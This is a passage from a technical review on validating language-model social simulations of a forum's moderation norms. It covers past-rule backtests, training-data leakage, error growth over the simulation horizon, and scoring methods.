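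Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants of two experiments on climate change. In one of them, researchers had told some of 4,003 Americans that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. This message describes a widespread opinion, not a norm in the sense used here. It barely changed people's intentions to speak up in public (0.007 SD), and the simulated effect was 0.028 SD. The two effects are equivalent within the chosen margin of 0.10 SD, but a guess of zero would also fall within that margin.

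The message did change people's beliefs about what others think, by 0.351 SD. The simulated change was 0.065 SD, less than a fifth as large. Four other models also underestimated the change, and at least one predicted a change in the wrong direction. Sonnet still reproduced the pattern of the change well. Its simulated participants, like the real ones, revised their beliefs the most when they had most underestimated public support. A simulation can therefore show correctly who changes most but get the size of the change wrong. The moderation norm may work partly by showing members that their neighbours disapprove of naming people, and a simulation could greatly understate this part of its effect.

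Shao and colleagues' other study shows how an inaccurate baseline can limit a simulated effect. Groups of five discussed a problem, and each member knew some facts that the others did not. Groups of real people mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts with an AI facilitator than without one. In groups played by Sonnet, the increase was 1.02. The Sonnet groups mentioned 27.24 facts even without a facilitator, so the increase could be at most 2.76. The models' willingness to share information therefore did not cancel out when groups with and without a facilitator were compared. In groups played by a Mistral model, the facilitator reduced the number of facts mentioned by 1.79, the opposite of its effect on real people.

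### Values and agreement in simulated groups

A simulated forum should contain people with different values, including those who care little about either privacy or open discussion. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested whether agents express the values researchers assign to them. They built about 1,200 characters from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Each character had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival (a concern with economic and physical security) to self-expression. Pairs of characters then discussed topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, and a separate language model judged which values each character had expressed.

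Only 44% of the characters played by GPT-4o clearly expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. The share was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% for the small model Gemma-4-E4B. By the same strict standard, only 2% to 6% of characters drifted in later conversations. Real people's values are also fairly stable, but these agents were mostly keeping values that were wrong from the start.

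Moderate characters were affected most. About 20% of the characters began in the middle of both scales, but after all the conversations only 7% to 13% were still there, depending on the model. The share who were both traditional and concerned with survival rose from 10% to between 18% and 39%. These figures are approximate because a language model did the judging. The topics may also have contributed, since people discussing unemployment benefits naturally talk about security. Losing moderates would matter a great deal on the forum, because a member with mild views on privacy might follow a simple rule but ignore a tedious one, so the norm's effect could depend on such members most.

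Characters with a persuasive style of arguing were especially likely to depart from their assigned values. Atif and colleagues also ran 82 characters without demographic details such as age, religion and occupation, and 71% of those played by GPT-4o expressed their values clearly. They suggest that the details interfere with the values. But the 82 characters covered all combinations of values evenly, whereas the full set had the survey's mix of values. Characters with definite positions were easier to play, so the different mix could explain some of the improvement. An evaluator can catch this failure early by checking what the simulated members express in their first few posts, before running a 30-day path.

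Simulated groups also tend to agree too readily. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites evidence that opinions converge more in role-played groups than among people. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this an "illusion of consensus". They describe a simulated town meeting at which rural residents, planners and poor tenants all come to support the same flood insurance subsidy, and nobody raises the risk of displacement. The meeting is an illustration rather than a measured result, but experiments with agents also suggest that they converge. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, let groups of four agents discuss how much to pay into a common pool over 20 rounds. Counterproposals dwindled, and agreement rose to its maximum. If the members of a simulated forum all come to accept the moderation norm within a week, the simulation will miss the faction that resents the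 queue and leaves for a private chat.

Muralidharan and colleagues ran that experiment mainly to find out why agents cooperate. After each round, they privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was acceptable. They then added or removed group discussion and a system that let agents with a good reputation choose their partners. Contributions could end up at similar levels for different reasons. Agents who had contributed less than their group raised their contributions by 0.39 for each unit of the gap when they could discuss it, but by only 0.07 when the only pressure was a loss of reputation. Asking the questions itself raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 out of 10 in all four models, because the answers became part of what the agents saw in the next round.

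These findings matter for validation even though the experiment compared agents only with other agents. Suppose the members of a simulated forum and the real one both mark 80% of the posts they should. The real members may do it because they expect their neighbours to, and the simulated members because the prompt mentions a suspension. The simulator would then match the real forum under this norm but predict the wrong rate if the forum dropped the suspension. The reasons for compliance are therefore worth checking as well as the rate. Anyone who questions the simulated members about their reasons should keep the answers out of the members' memories, or the questions will alter the result.

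### Validating on past rule changes

The best available test for the forum is a rule change whose result is already known. Suppose that two years ago it began to hold all posts with photographs of people until a moderator had approved them. An evaluator could use this photo rule, along with similar changes elsewhere, as follows:

1. Collect past rule changes, including some that failed. If every rule in the set improved privacy, a simulator that always predicts an improvement will look accurate.
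2. Estimate each real effect by comparing the forum with a similar one that kept its old rules. A plain comparison of before and after would also pick up the season and the news.
3. Choose in advance how large an error is tolerable, given the decision that depends on the estimate.
4. Simulate each change with and without the rule, starting from archived days before it took effect. Use the same model, prompts and settings as for the new norm.
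5. Compare the simulated and real effects, then the steps in between, such as how many posts members marked and how long those posts waited.
6. Report every comparison, including the bad ones.

Shao and colleagues provide a way to tell whether a test of this kind can be informative before anyone runs a simulation. Let *b* be the real effect, SE its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) and *δ* the tolerable error. A guess of no effect passes the test if

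|*b*| + 1.645 × SE < *δ*

An independent simulation can pass only if *δ*, the error the evaluator tolerates, is larger than 1.645 × SE. Suppose the photo rule raised the forum's privacy score by 0.16, with a standard error of 0.04, and *δ* is 0.12. The smallest error bound any simulation could achieve is 1.645 × 0.04 = 0.066, so passing is possible. A pass is also informative, because a guess that the rule had no effect would have a bound of 0.16 + 0.066 = 0.226 and fail.

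Suppose the simulator predicts an effect of 0.13 with a standard error of 0.02. It is off by 0.03, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.04² + 0.02²), or about 0.045. Adding 1.645 times this to 0.03 gives 0.104, which is below 0.12, so the simulator passes. If the photo rule had raised privacy by only 0.04, the guess of no effect would have passed too, at 0.106, and the evaluator would have learned very little about the simulator from seeing it match that result.

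Testing a simulator on one rule change isn't enough, because it can get one right by luck. Random guessing would get the direction of the effect right for five independent changes only 1 time in 32. Testing several changes also lets the evaluator correct the size of the estimates. If simulated effects have been about twice the real ones, as with GPT-4's survey predictions, it is reasonable to halve the estimate for the new norm, provided it resembles the old ones.

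*GPS-Bench* applies a similar approach to government policy. It scores simulated actors and consequences against official records and reports every result alongside that of a trivial baseline. According to its review of earlier work, some researchers instead judged simulated consequences by how plausible they seemed. The ALFWorld replays show that a path can seem entirely plausible and still be wrong from its first mistake onward.

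### Leaks from training data

Past rule changes have a serious drawback as tests, because the simulator may reproduce results described in the model's training text without being able to predict the effect of a new norm. That text almost certainly covers famous cases, such as a national smoking ban, but probably not the results of the forum's photo rule, particularly if only members can read the archive. Small, obscure rule changes are therefore better for validation, although their effects are harder to measure precisely.

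*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proves that scores on past events, however many there are, can't establish how much of a model's accuracy comes from memory. A simulator that gets 80% of past changes right might also get 80% of new ones right, or it might get only 50% right because it remembered some of the past results. The paper identifies three sources of information that can separate skill from memory, and an evaluator could adapt all three to the forum. The evaluator could repeat the test with a model whose training ended before the rule change. They could also compare the model's accuracy on changes from just before and just after the end of its training, assuming that its real skill doesn't jump at that date. Finally, they could alter the case so that the remembered result no longer fits, for example by having the simulated moderator approve every photograph within a minute.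 If the simulator still reports a large gain in privacy, the gain can't come from the rule.

Simpler precautions are less reliable. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers test trading programs on past markets, points out that a model may contain a fact even if it fails to state it when questioned. Changing the names in a case can leave enough clues to identify it. Accuracy may also fall on events after the end of training because the world has changed, not because the model can no longer rely on memory. Questioning a model can also give ambiguous results. In Shao and colleagues' checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized the American climate experiment in all 20 trials but never reproduced the 79% figure that the experiment had used.

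Another approach is to filter the evidence. The procedure in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) has a model list the facts behind a forecast, flags those that became public only after the cutoff date, and has the model forecast again using only the remaining facts. This works for forecasts with explicit reasons but is less suitable for a simulated forum, where a remembered outcome might influence the tone of many posts without appearing as a stated fact.

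Even without leaks, a validation supports estimates only over a similar length of time. If the evaluator compared the simulated and actual effects of the photo rule after 30 days, a good match is no reason to trust a simulation of the new norm after 200 days.

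## Choosing how far ahead to simulate

A short horizon, with few transitions before scoring, misses effects of the norm that take time to appear. A longer horizon can include them, but it also lets more simulator error build up. The best length depends on how quickly the norm's effects appear and how accurate the simulator is, and a poor choice can reverse the ranking of two norms.

### How the horizon can decide the ranking

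Suppose the forum is comparing two other norms for privacy. Under norm A, the software blacks out the names of private persons. Under norm B, members must talk to a neighbour before posting about them. Norm A raises the value score for privacy by 0.3 within three days, and the gain lasts. Norm B lowers the score by 0.1 until day 5 because the conversations set off gossip. Then neighbours get used to settling matters in person, and by day 12 the score is 0.5 above its starting level.

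| Horizon | Change in score, A | Change in score, B | Average per transition, A | Average per transition, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.3 | -0.1 | 0.100 | -0.033 |
| 5 days | 0.3 | -0.1 | 0.060 | -0.020 |
| 12 days | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.042 |

Norm A scores higher at 3 and 5 days, and norm B scores higher at 12. If B's score rises at a constant rate after day 5, it overtakes A's on day 10.

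Norm A's average per transition falls from 0.1 at day 3 to 0.025 at day 12 because the path is longer, although nothing got worse in between. Anyone comparing A's published degree at 3 days with B's at 12 would therefore pick A, even though B does more for privacy by day 12.

B overtakes A later if the evaluator averages the scores of all the states visited, because B's bad start then counts too. At 12 days A still leads, with an average gain of 0.275 against B's 0.1. If both norms keep their gains, B's average overtakes A's on day 23.

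Sometimes no horizon is long enough to give a stable ranking of the options. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), a paper on energy system planning, gives an example with two options. The cost of one rises steadily, while the cost of the other alternates between higher and lower than the first. Which option is cheaper overall depends on the year in which the planner stops counting, and the answer keeps changing no matter how far ahead the planner looks.

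### How much error can build up

To see what a longer horizon costs, we need a measure of how wrong one simulated step is. Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions *p* and *q* are:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ<sub>*s*</sub> |*p*(*s*) - *q*(*s*)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. If a name spreads with probability 0.30 on the real forum and 0.31 in the simulator, and only one other outcome is possible, the distance is (0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.01.

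Suppose that, from any state, the simulator's distribution for the next state is within distance *e* of the true one. Let *D*<sub>*l*</sub> be the distance between the simulated and true distributions after *l* steps. Both start from the same states, so *D*<sub>0</sub> = 0. Now imagine a mixed case, in which the forum really runs for *l* - 1 days and the simulator supplies only the last day. The mixed case is within *e* of reality, since only its last day can be wrong. It is within *D*<sub>*l*-1</sub> of the full simulation, since both use the simulator for the last day, and applying the same step to two distributions can't move them further apart. Therefore

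*D*<sub>*l*</sub> ≤ *D*<sub>*l*-1</sub> + *e*, and so *D*<sub>*l*</sub> ≤ *l* × *e*

A value score lies between -1 and 1, so misplacing a share *D* of the probability changes the expected score by at most 2*D*. The final-state alignment degree is therefore off by at most 2*le*. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proves the same linear growth for agents that learn by acting inside a model. Such results go back to the "simulation lemma" in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which bounds the error in a predicted outcome when the model of the environment is slightly wrong.

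With *e* = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 after 10 days and 0.6 after 30. A relative alignment compares two simulated degrees, so its bound is twice as large, 4*le*. The late ranking of norms A and B is therefore much harder to establish than the early one. Norm A's lead of 0.4 on day 3 is certain if *e* is below 0.4/12, or about 0.033, but norm B's lead of 0.2 on day 12 is certain only if *e* is below 0.2/48, or about 0.004.

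The other formulas have different bounds. For the average over visited states, the bound is *e*(*l* + 1), about half as large, because the early states are more accurate. For the average change per transition, as in the table above, it is 2*e* at any horizon. This doesn't make the norm's effect easier to detect, because the formula divides both the error and the norm's effect by *l*.

The value of *e* may also be larger under the new norm than on archived days. Janner and colleagues found that a model's error grew as the agent's behaviour moved away from the behaviour in the training data, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

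### Why the bound is a worst case

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) improves the bound by tracking how much the two distributions overlap. Each step preserves at least a share 1 - *e* of the overlap, so the distance after *l* steps is at most 1 - (1 - *e*)<sup>*l*</sup>. At *e* = 0.01, this limits the error in the degree to 0.19 after 10 steps, compared with 0.20 under the 2*le* bound. After 200 steps the limit is 1.73, whereas 2*le* gives 4, even though the error can never exceed 2.

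They also construct a case that reaches their bound, which shows what a simulator must get wrong to do that much harm. In the forum example, a secret starts out safe and privacy scores 1. The secret never leaks on the real forum, but in the simulator it leaks with probability *e* each day, after which privacy scores -1 permanently. Every error lowers the score by its full range and is never reversed.

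Most errors do less damage than the worst case. A simulator may get the wording of a post wrong without affecting privacy, or its errors may partly cancel, as when it exaggerates a quarrel one day and understates it the next. Some systems also settle down regardless of earlier events. *SmallWorlds* (2025) reports that prediction error fell over time for a spinning object, probably because the object came to rest, which made it easy to predict. A mistake about who has read a leaked message is closer to the worst case, because reading it can't be undone.

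People often estimate the effect of a long horizon by raising one-step accuracy to the power *l*. Wang, Todd and colleagues do this with GPT-4's best accuracy on changing states, 0.599, and conclude that accuracy would fall below 1% after ten steps. This is an extrapolation, since they always gave the model the true previous state. The calculation estimates how often ten predictions in a row would all be exactly right if errors were independent, but to estimate an alignment degree, only the average score has to be right.

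A simulator can often fail to match reality even when its distribution has no error. A perfect simulator of a fair coin matches the real coin half the time, so the chance that it matches all ten of ten tosses is about 0.1%, yet its *e* is 0. The worse of two simulators can even be more accurate. If a member removes Mr Hill's name with probability 0.7, a simulator that always removes it matches reality 70% of the time, but its *e* is 0.3. A simulator that removes it with probability 0.7 has an *e* of 0, but matches only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

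This may also explain why long simulations often go badly wrong even though the theory predicts that error grows only linearly. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that the usual cause is how one-step error is measured rather than how it accumulates. Developers often train models to predict a single next state, and these predictions can look accurate while the total variation distance is large. The paper also notes that this distance is hard to estimate directly. For a forum, estimating it is practically impossible, and measuring it on a few fields of the record gives only a minimum for the full distance. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding how horizon and accuracy trade off than for certifying a result.

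### Calculating the best horizon

The two kinds of error can be added up if we know how quickly the norm works. Suppose its effect grows toward a long-run level *F*, and the remaining gap shrinks by a constant proportion each step, so that after *l* steps the effect is *F*(1 - exp(-*l*/*T*)). Here *T* is the number of steps in which the norm achieves about 63% of its effect. A simulation that stops at *l* misses *F* exp(-*l*/*T*), and the worst-case total error is

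*F* exp(-*l*/*T*) + 2*le*

An extra step is worthwhile as long as it reduces the missed part by more than 2*e*. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best horizon:

*l* = *T* ln(*F*/(2*eT*))

For *F* = 0.6 and *T* = 5 days, this is about 9 days if *e* is 0.01 and 17 days if *e* is 0.002.

| Horizon | Missed effect | Total error if *e* = 0.01 | Total error if *e* = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
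| 5 days | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 9 days | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 17 days | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 30 days | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Even at the best horizon, the worst-case error for the less accurate simulator is nearly half the effect it is measuring. Making the simulator five times as accurate adds only 8 days to the best horizon but cuts the smallest total error by two thirds. If the baseline needs simulating too, 4*e* replaces 2*e*, and the best horizons shrink to about 5 and 14 days.

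If *e* is 0.06 or more, the formula gives a horizon of zero, which means guessing "no effect" has a better guarantee than simulating. Janner and colleagues' original bound was also best when the agent didn't use the model at all. Short simulated paths gave a better bound only after they measured the model's error in new situations instead of making a pessimistic assumption about it.

The forum can do something similar with its past rule changes. Suppose the simulated effect of the photo rule was off by 0.03 after 30 days, or 0.001 a day if the error grew evenly. Using 0.001 in place of 2*e* gives a horizon of about 24 days. Tracking the rule's real effect day by day also gives a rough value for *T*. One old rule is weak evidence for either the error rate or *T*, and the best horizon is very sensitive to *T*, so it makes sense to try several values of *T*.

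The formula also assumes that the effect moves steadily in one direction. Norm B's effect doesn't, so a simulation that stops on day 5 gets the sign of the effect wrong rather than just underestimating its size. If there is reason to expect an early setback, as when a norm requires people to learn a new habit, the horizon has to extend well past it, even if that increases the total error.

### What happens in long simulations

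Measured drift varies a great deal between simulators. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports that its simulator passed 96.8% of checks on the state in the first five steps and 91.7% after step 25. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline on school science experiments. A model that predicted each step from its own previous prediction scored 94.45 out of 100 for correct facts at one step and 73.66 at ten. Even here, the shortcut of raising the one-step score to the tenth power was too pessimistic, since it would have suggested about 56.

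Their alternative predicts the changes for all ten steps in a single call, and a program then applies them to the starting state. Its score fell only from 96.36 to 89.38. Part of this improvement comes from other changes in design and training. In a closer comparison, on a simulated business and with the same training, the single call scored 3.1 points higher on average.

Wang, Gao and colleagues also added a false fact to the business's starting state, an extra loss of $5,000 a week. This lowered the step-by-step model's score by 8 to 14 points at every horizon up to ten steps, and the fully trained single-call model's score by an average of 1.7 points. A false fact irrelevant to the score barely lowered it for either model.

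The single call suits a business plan better than a forum, because it requires the whole sequence of actions in advance. On the forum, what a member writes on day 5 depends on what others wrote on day 4. A simulator could also predict the members' replies, but that is a harder task than the one Wang, Gao and colleagues tested.

The best simulator for one step may not be the best for twenty. In tests on text adventures, the step-by-step model predicted the game's score with a much smaller error than the alternative after one step (0.217 against 1.276), but with a much larger error after twenty (4.689 against 2.204). Anyone choosing a simulator for a 30-day estimate should therefore compare candidates over 30 days.

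For a relative alignment, it matters even more whether the simulator responds to differences in what people do. A simulator that drifts toward the same typical future under every norm would show no difference between norms, however plausible each path is. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested this responsiveness by continuing the same company history under three plans, including aggressive growth and cost cutting, and checking whether each prediction was closest to the outcome of its own plan. After they corrected for how similar the outcomes were, only the single-call model followed the plans reliably, and its margin was small.

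Social simulations also have trouble predicting reversals. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (Zhang, Ai et al., 2026) compared simulated reactions on Chinese social media with the real course of events, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For an existing simulator that summarizes the public mood in text, the divergence was 0.0492 over the default length, 1.2490 over the full course, and 1.6425 for events in which opinion reversed.

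They attribute this to summaries such as "the crowd is cooling down", which don't specify how many people are neutral. Small misreadings accumulate, and if agents lean even slightly toward the majority, it keeps growing once the outside news stops. Tracking the share of people in each state of opinion reduced the long-run divergence to 0.3089 and the divergence for reversals to 0.5434. This is a reason to record how many forum members support the norm instead of describing the mood in words. Otherwise, the simulation might extend norm B's bad first week indefinitely, and a longer horizon would then strengthen the wrong conclusion.

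### Ways to reach further

One remedy, used by Janner and colleagues, is to start many short simulated paths from states the agent really reached, instead of a few long ones from the beginning. In their test with a simulated one-legged robot, gradually lengthening the paths from 1 to 15 steps worked best, though single-step paths were surprisingly hard to beat. Paths of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 were too inaccurate to be useful.

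A forum that has never tried the norm has no real states under it from which to restart a simulation. Its archive can supply real states for the run without the norm, but restarting only that run would remove errors from one side of the comparison and leave them on the other. The forum can avoid this by trying the norm. If it applies the norm for a week, simulations can start from the real state on the seventh day, and errors build up only from there.

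Another remedy is to take longer steps. Four weekly steps replace 28 daily ones, which lowers the bound if a weekly step's error is less than seven times a daily step's. A weekly simulator can skip details that don't matter in the long run. But a year of the archive contains only 52 weeks to learn from, and longer steps hide more of the delays that the norm causes.

An evaluator could also stop each path when the simulator becomes unreliable. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) chooses the horizon separately for each state, based on the model's accumulated error around that state. That works for planning a robot's movements, but it is risky for comparing norms. The simulator is probably least reliable during unusual disputes, so paths containing them would end early, though the norm may matter most there. An evaluator should at least simulate both norms for the same number of days.

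Shorter horizons also help when someone searches through many versions of a norm. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent planning with an estimated model can choose better plans with a shorter horizon than the true one. A long horizon gives more plans a chance to score highest, including plans that do so only because of the model's mistakes. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes results in which the best horizon lengthened as the model became more accurate. The genetic algorithm that Montes and Sierra used to tune tax rates would run the same risk with a flawed simulator.

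These studies usually shorten the horizon by discounting, which multiplies the score at step *t* by *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is about 1/(1 - *γ*), so *γ* = 0.9 corresponds to about ten steps. Discounting avoids a sudden cut-off and can stabilize the preferred option in cases where it would otherwise keep changing as the horizon grows. In the energy example, discounting at 3% a year made the preferred option stable once the planner looked about 17 years ahead.

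But the choice of discount factor can affect the ranking as much as the choice of a fixed horizon. If the gains from norms A and B last forever, A ranks higher when *γ* is 0.9 and B ranks higher when it is 0.95. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one option is better for very low and very high values of *γ* and the other is better in between.

People also discount either because they think later privacy matters less or because they distrust the later part of the simulation. Distrust is a poor reason to discount an alignment degree, because discounting makes a serious but uncertain harm on day 60 look like a small one, and a reader can't tell the two apart from the final number.

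The best remedy is to report the degree at several horizons, which requires no extra simulation because every 30-day path contains the shorter ones. *PAN* (2025), which describes a simulator that generates video, reports consistency for each length from 1 to 9 steps. The curves for norms A and B would cross around day 10, and the error range at each point would show whether the crossing is believable. The evaluator should still name the horizon for the decision in advance, because choosing it afterwards would let them pick which norm wins. Comparing curves from different simulators is harder. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, notes that the field has no common protocol for measuring drift and leaves open whether the growth of error can be bounded for a given design.

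### Can anyone know the long-run consequences?

Some philosophers doubt that any horizon is long enough. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Many ordinary acts affect who later meets whom and which children are born, and the effects spread through all later generations. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so Lenman argues that they give a consequentialist very little reason to prefer one act to another. The forum's norm could also have such effects if two neighbours meet through a thread about a lost cat and have a child.

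An older reply is that the effects of most acts fade with time. J. J. C. Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. The calculation of the best horizon makes a similar assumption, that the norm's effect levels off at *F*. This is reasonable for privacy on one forum, but it doesn't answer Lenman, because the effects of who is born may not fade.

A stronger reply is that unforeseeable effects don't favour either option. The norm might lead to a future tyrant's birth, but having no norm might do so just as easily, so these possibilities cancel in the expected value. Lenman doubts that ignorance justifies treating them as equally likely. Hilary Greaves, in "Cluelessness" (2016), defends the reply for cases like this one, where we have no reason to expect the effects to favour either option. She also points out that the problem isn't limited to consequentialism, because any plausible moral view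 gives consequences some weight.

Greaves is more troubled by cases where there are good reasons to expect lasting effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. Under the moderation norm, members might learn over several years to think before naming someone, or they might move their gossip into private chats where nobody can correct it. These effects don't cancel by symmetry. Greaves considers the view that a reasonable person would then have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. On that view, neither option has to come out better than the other.

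Simulating year five still requires assuming some balance between the two effects, and running more paths only repeats that assumption. The evaluator can instead vary the balance and see whether the norm stays ahead. If it falls behind anywhere within the plausible range, the simulation hasn't settled the long-run question.

The forum can also agree to review the norm after 30 days. The simulation then has to extend only to the review, except for harm that repealing the norm wouldn't undo. If a false accusation makes Mr Hill sell his house, the forum can't reverse the sale, so such outcomes need separate attention even when the simulation covers a short period.

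## Scoring the states and stating the error

After 30 simulated days, the state of the forum is a record with a few dozen fields and the text of about 1,200 posts. To compute an alignment degree, someone has to turn this into one number for privacy and another for open discussion. The degree also needs an error range, because new paths, another simulator or another scorer would change it.

### Getting a number from text

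The simplest scores use measured variables, such as the gap between two players' gains in the prisoner's dilemma. On the forum, a program can count exposures, cases where one reader learned something personal about one resident without that resident's consent. If 20,000 exposures in a month count as the worst case, the value score is 1 - 2 × exposures/20,000, and a month with 7,000 exposures scores 0.30. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but it treats a babysitter's surname and a neighbour's illness as equally private.

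A checklist can make such distinctions. Sierra and colleagues propose basing preferences on how far each state satisfies a set of properties tied to the value, but they leave open how to measure this. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, use checklists to find out which values AI agents act on. For each item, a language model gives the agent's path 0, 1 or 2 points by matching it to descriptions of behaviour. Psychologists proofread the items, which have different weights. The result is the weighted share of the possible points:

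share = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *y*<sub>*i*</sub> / (2 Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of item *i* and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> its points. The same formula works for a single state, and doubling the share and subtracting 1 gives a value score. A checklist for privacy might ask whether names have stayed within the circle their owners agreed to (weight 3), whether health and money matters have stayed private (weight 2), and whether residents can get posts about themselves removed (weight 1). If a state gets 1, 2 and 0 points, its share is 7/12 and its value score is 0.17.

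People can also rate states directly, but 100 paths with the norm and 100 without it contain about 240,000 posts, so members would rate a sample and a language model calibrated on their ratings would score the rest. Suppose the members' ratings are, on average, -0.3 + 1.5 × the model's score. The -0.3 cancels in a relative alignment, but the effect computed from the model's scores must still be multiplied by 1.5. For example, an effect of 0.10 on the model's scale is 0.15 on the members' scale.

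A scoring function can also be learned from comparisons of whole paths, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do. Their training data consist of pairs of paths, each with a grade *y* between 0 and 1 for how much better the first path serves the value. When exact grades aren't available, they suggest asking people to rate both paths and computing

*y* = exp(*r*<sub>1</sub>) / [exp(*r*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>2</sub>)]

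where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the ratings. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.73. A neural network then learns a score for each state and action, such that the totals along the paths reproduce the grades. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits the grades perfectly and a chain of comparisons links all the paths, the learned totals for those paths differ from the true ones only by a shared constant. This constant cancels in a relative alignment.

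In a firefighting simulation, a network trained on 10,000 pairs, with its outputs limited to between -1 and 1, picked the better of two paths more than 98% of the time. In a route-choice simulation, it was right every time. But both simulations described states as short lists of features, and a known scoring function produced the grades without error. Ratings of forum discussions would be much noisier. The rating scale also affects the result. If raters switch from a five-point scale to a ten-point scale and a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, the grade rises from 0.73 to 0.88 and the learned scores spread out.

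### What the estimate requires of a scorer

A score has to mean the same thing in every state. Someone who reads a path from beginning to end may get used to leaks and treat later ones as minor. Scoring the states in random order, with fixed examples of what -1, 0 and 1 look like, reduces this risk. Mixing a few already scored states into each batch shows whether the standard has drifted.

The scale also needs to be fine enough to separate answers of different quality. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, point out that a five-point scale gives such answers the same score. They ask the judging model for a score out of 100 and average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The weighting helps even on a five-point scale. A model that assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 3 gets an average of 3.6, and one that assigns 90% and 10% gets 3.9, though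 both would answer "4" if asked for a single score.

Scorers shouldn't know which norm applied, since they may expect a privacy rule to improve privacy. Even with the text of the norm removed, a phrase like "awaiting approval" reveals it. The evaluator can delete such phrases when privacy is being scored. But the delay matters for open discussion, so scorers of that value should see how many hours each post took to appear, but not why.

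The scorer should also be separate from the simulator. If one model does both jobs and misses that "the nurse with the red door" identifies someone, it will neither simulate the resulting gossip nor lower the privacy score. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) lists self-preference among the known biases of judging models, along with sensitivity to order and length. A scorer from another developer is less likely to miss the same things, but it won't correct the simulator's mistakes. When Yang and colleagues gave their judgement model Jev its own wrong prediction of an opponent's move, it chose the best response to the predicted move in 24 of 26 calls.

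The evaluator can easily check the whole procedure by comparing two sets of paths simulated under the same norm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test on two samples from one model. If the forum's scorer gives the two sets clearly different scores, something other than the norm is affecting the scores. The evaluator should also plant an obvious leak in a few states and confirm that their privacy scores fall.

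### Testing pair judgements

A scorer can compare two states and report which it prefers, instead of scoring each one separately. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that comparisons by language models tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgement. But the average of changes adds up many comparisons, and the sum is meaningful only if those comparisons are consistent with one another.

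For any three states A, B and C, the preferences should satisfy

Prf(A, C) = Prf(A, B) + Prf(B, C)

If a scorer gives 0.3 for A to B, 0.4 for B to C and 0.5 for A to C, the two steps add up to 0.7, which is 0.2 more than the direct comparison. The sum along a path then depends on how many intermediate states the scorer compares.

Small systematic errors matter most here because they add up. Suppose privacy declines a little every day for 30 days. A scorer who judges each day "about the same" as the last gives a total of 0, but might give -0.5 when comparing the first day with the last. Another scorer might favour whichever state comes second by 0.02, which adds 0.6 over the month. Comparing each pair in both orders and taking half of Prf(A, B) - Prf(B, A) removes this order bias, but doesn't correct for the missed decline. To detect that, the evaluator can compare the sum of the 30 daily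 judgements with a single judgement of the whole month.

Language models often fail even weaker tests. Wang, Song and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, judge answers to questions. The scores it gave individual answers conflicted with its pairwise comparisons in 23.3% of cases, and 15.2% of the groups of answers they checked contained a contradiction, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Most contradictions involved ties, where A equalled B and B equalled C but A and C differed. Using a finer scale and probabilities reduced the two rates to 14.9% and 4.4%. *Can LLMs Rank?* reports that contradictory rankings are common in general, and more so with weaker judges.

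*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most of this inconsistency often matter least for the final ranking, because the two items are almost equally good. This is less reassuring for someone averaging changes than for someone ranking ten answers, because the average consists almost entirely of comparisons between one day and a very similar next day.

A scorer can fail the test without being confused. In the prisoner's dilemma, the preference function that divides a player's gain by the new total also fails, since the first two gains of 6 score 1 and 1/2 separately but 1 together. Someone may value gains that way, but the average of changes then no longer measures the difference between the first and last states. If the evaluator wants that difference, the safest solution is to score single states and subtract, so that the changes always add up to the last score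 minus the first.

### Sampling error

A new set of random paths would give a slightly different degree. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation:

SE = *s* / √*x*

where *x* is the number of independent paths and *s* is the standard deviation of their scores. If the forum's privacy scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 paths give a standard error of 0.02. About 95% of intervals that extend 1.96 standard errors either way contain the simulator's true average. Halving the error takes four times as many paths.

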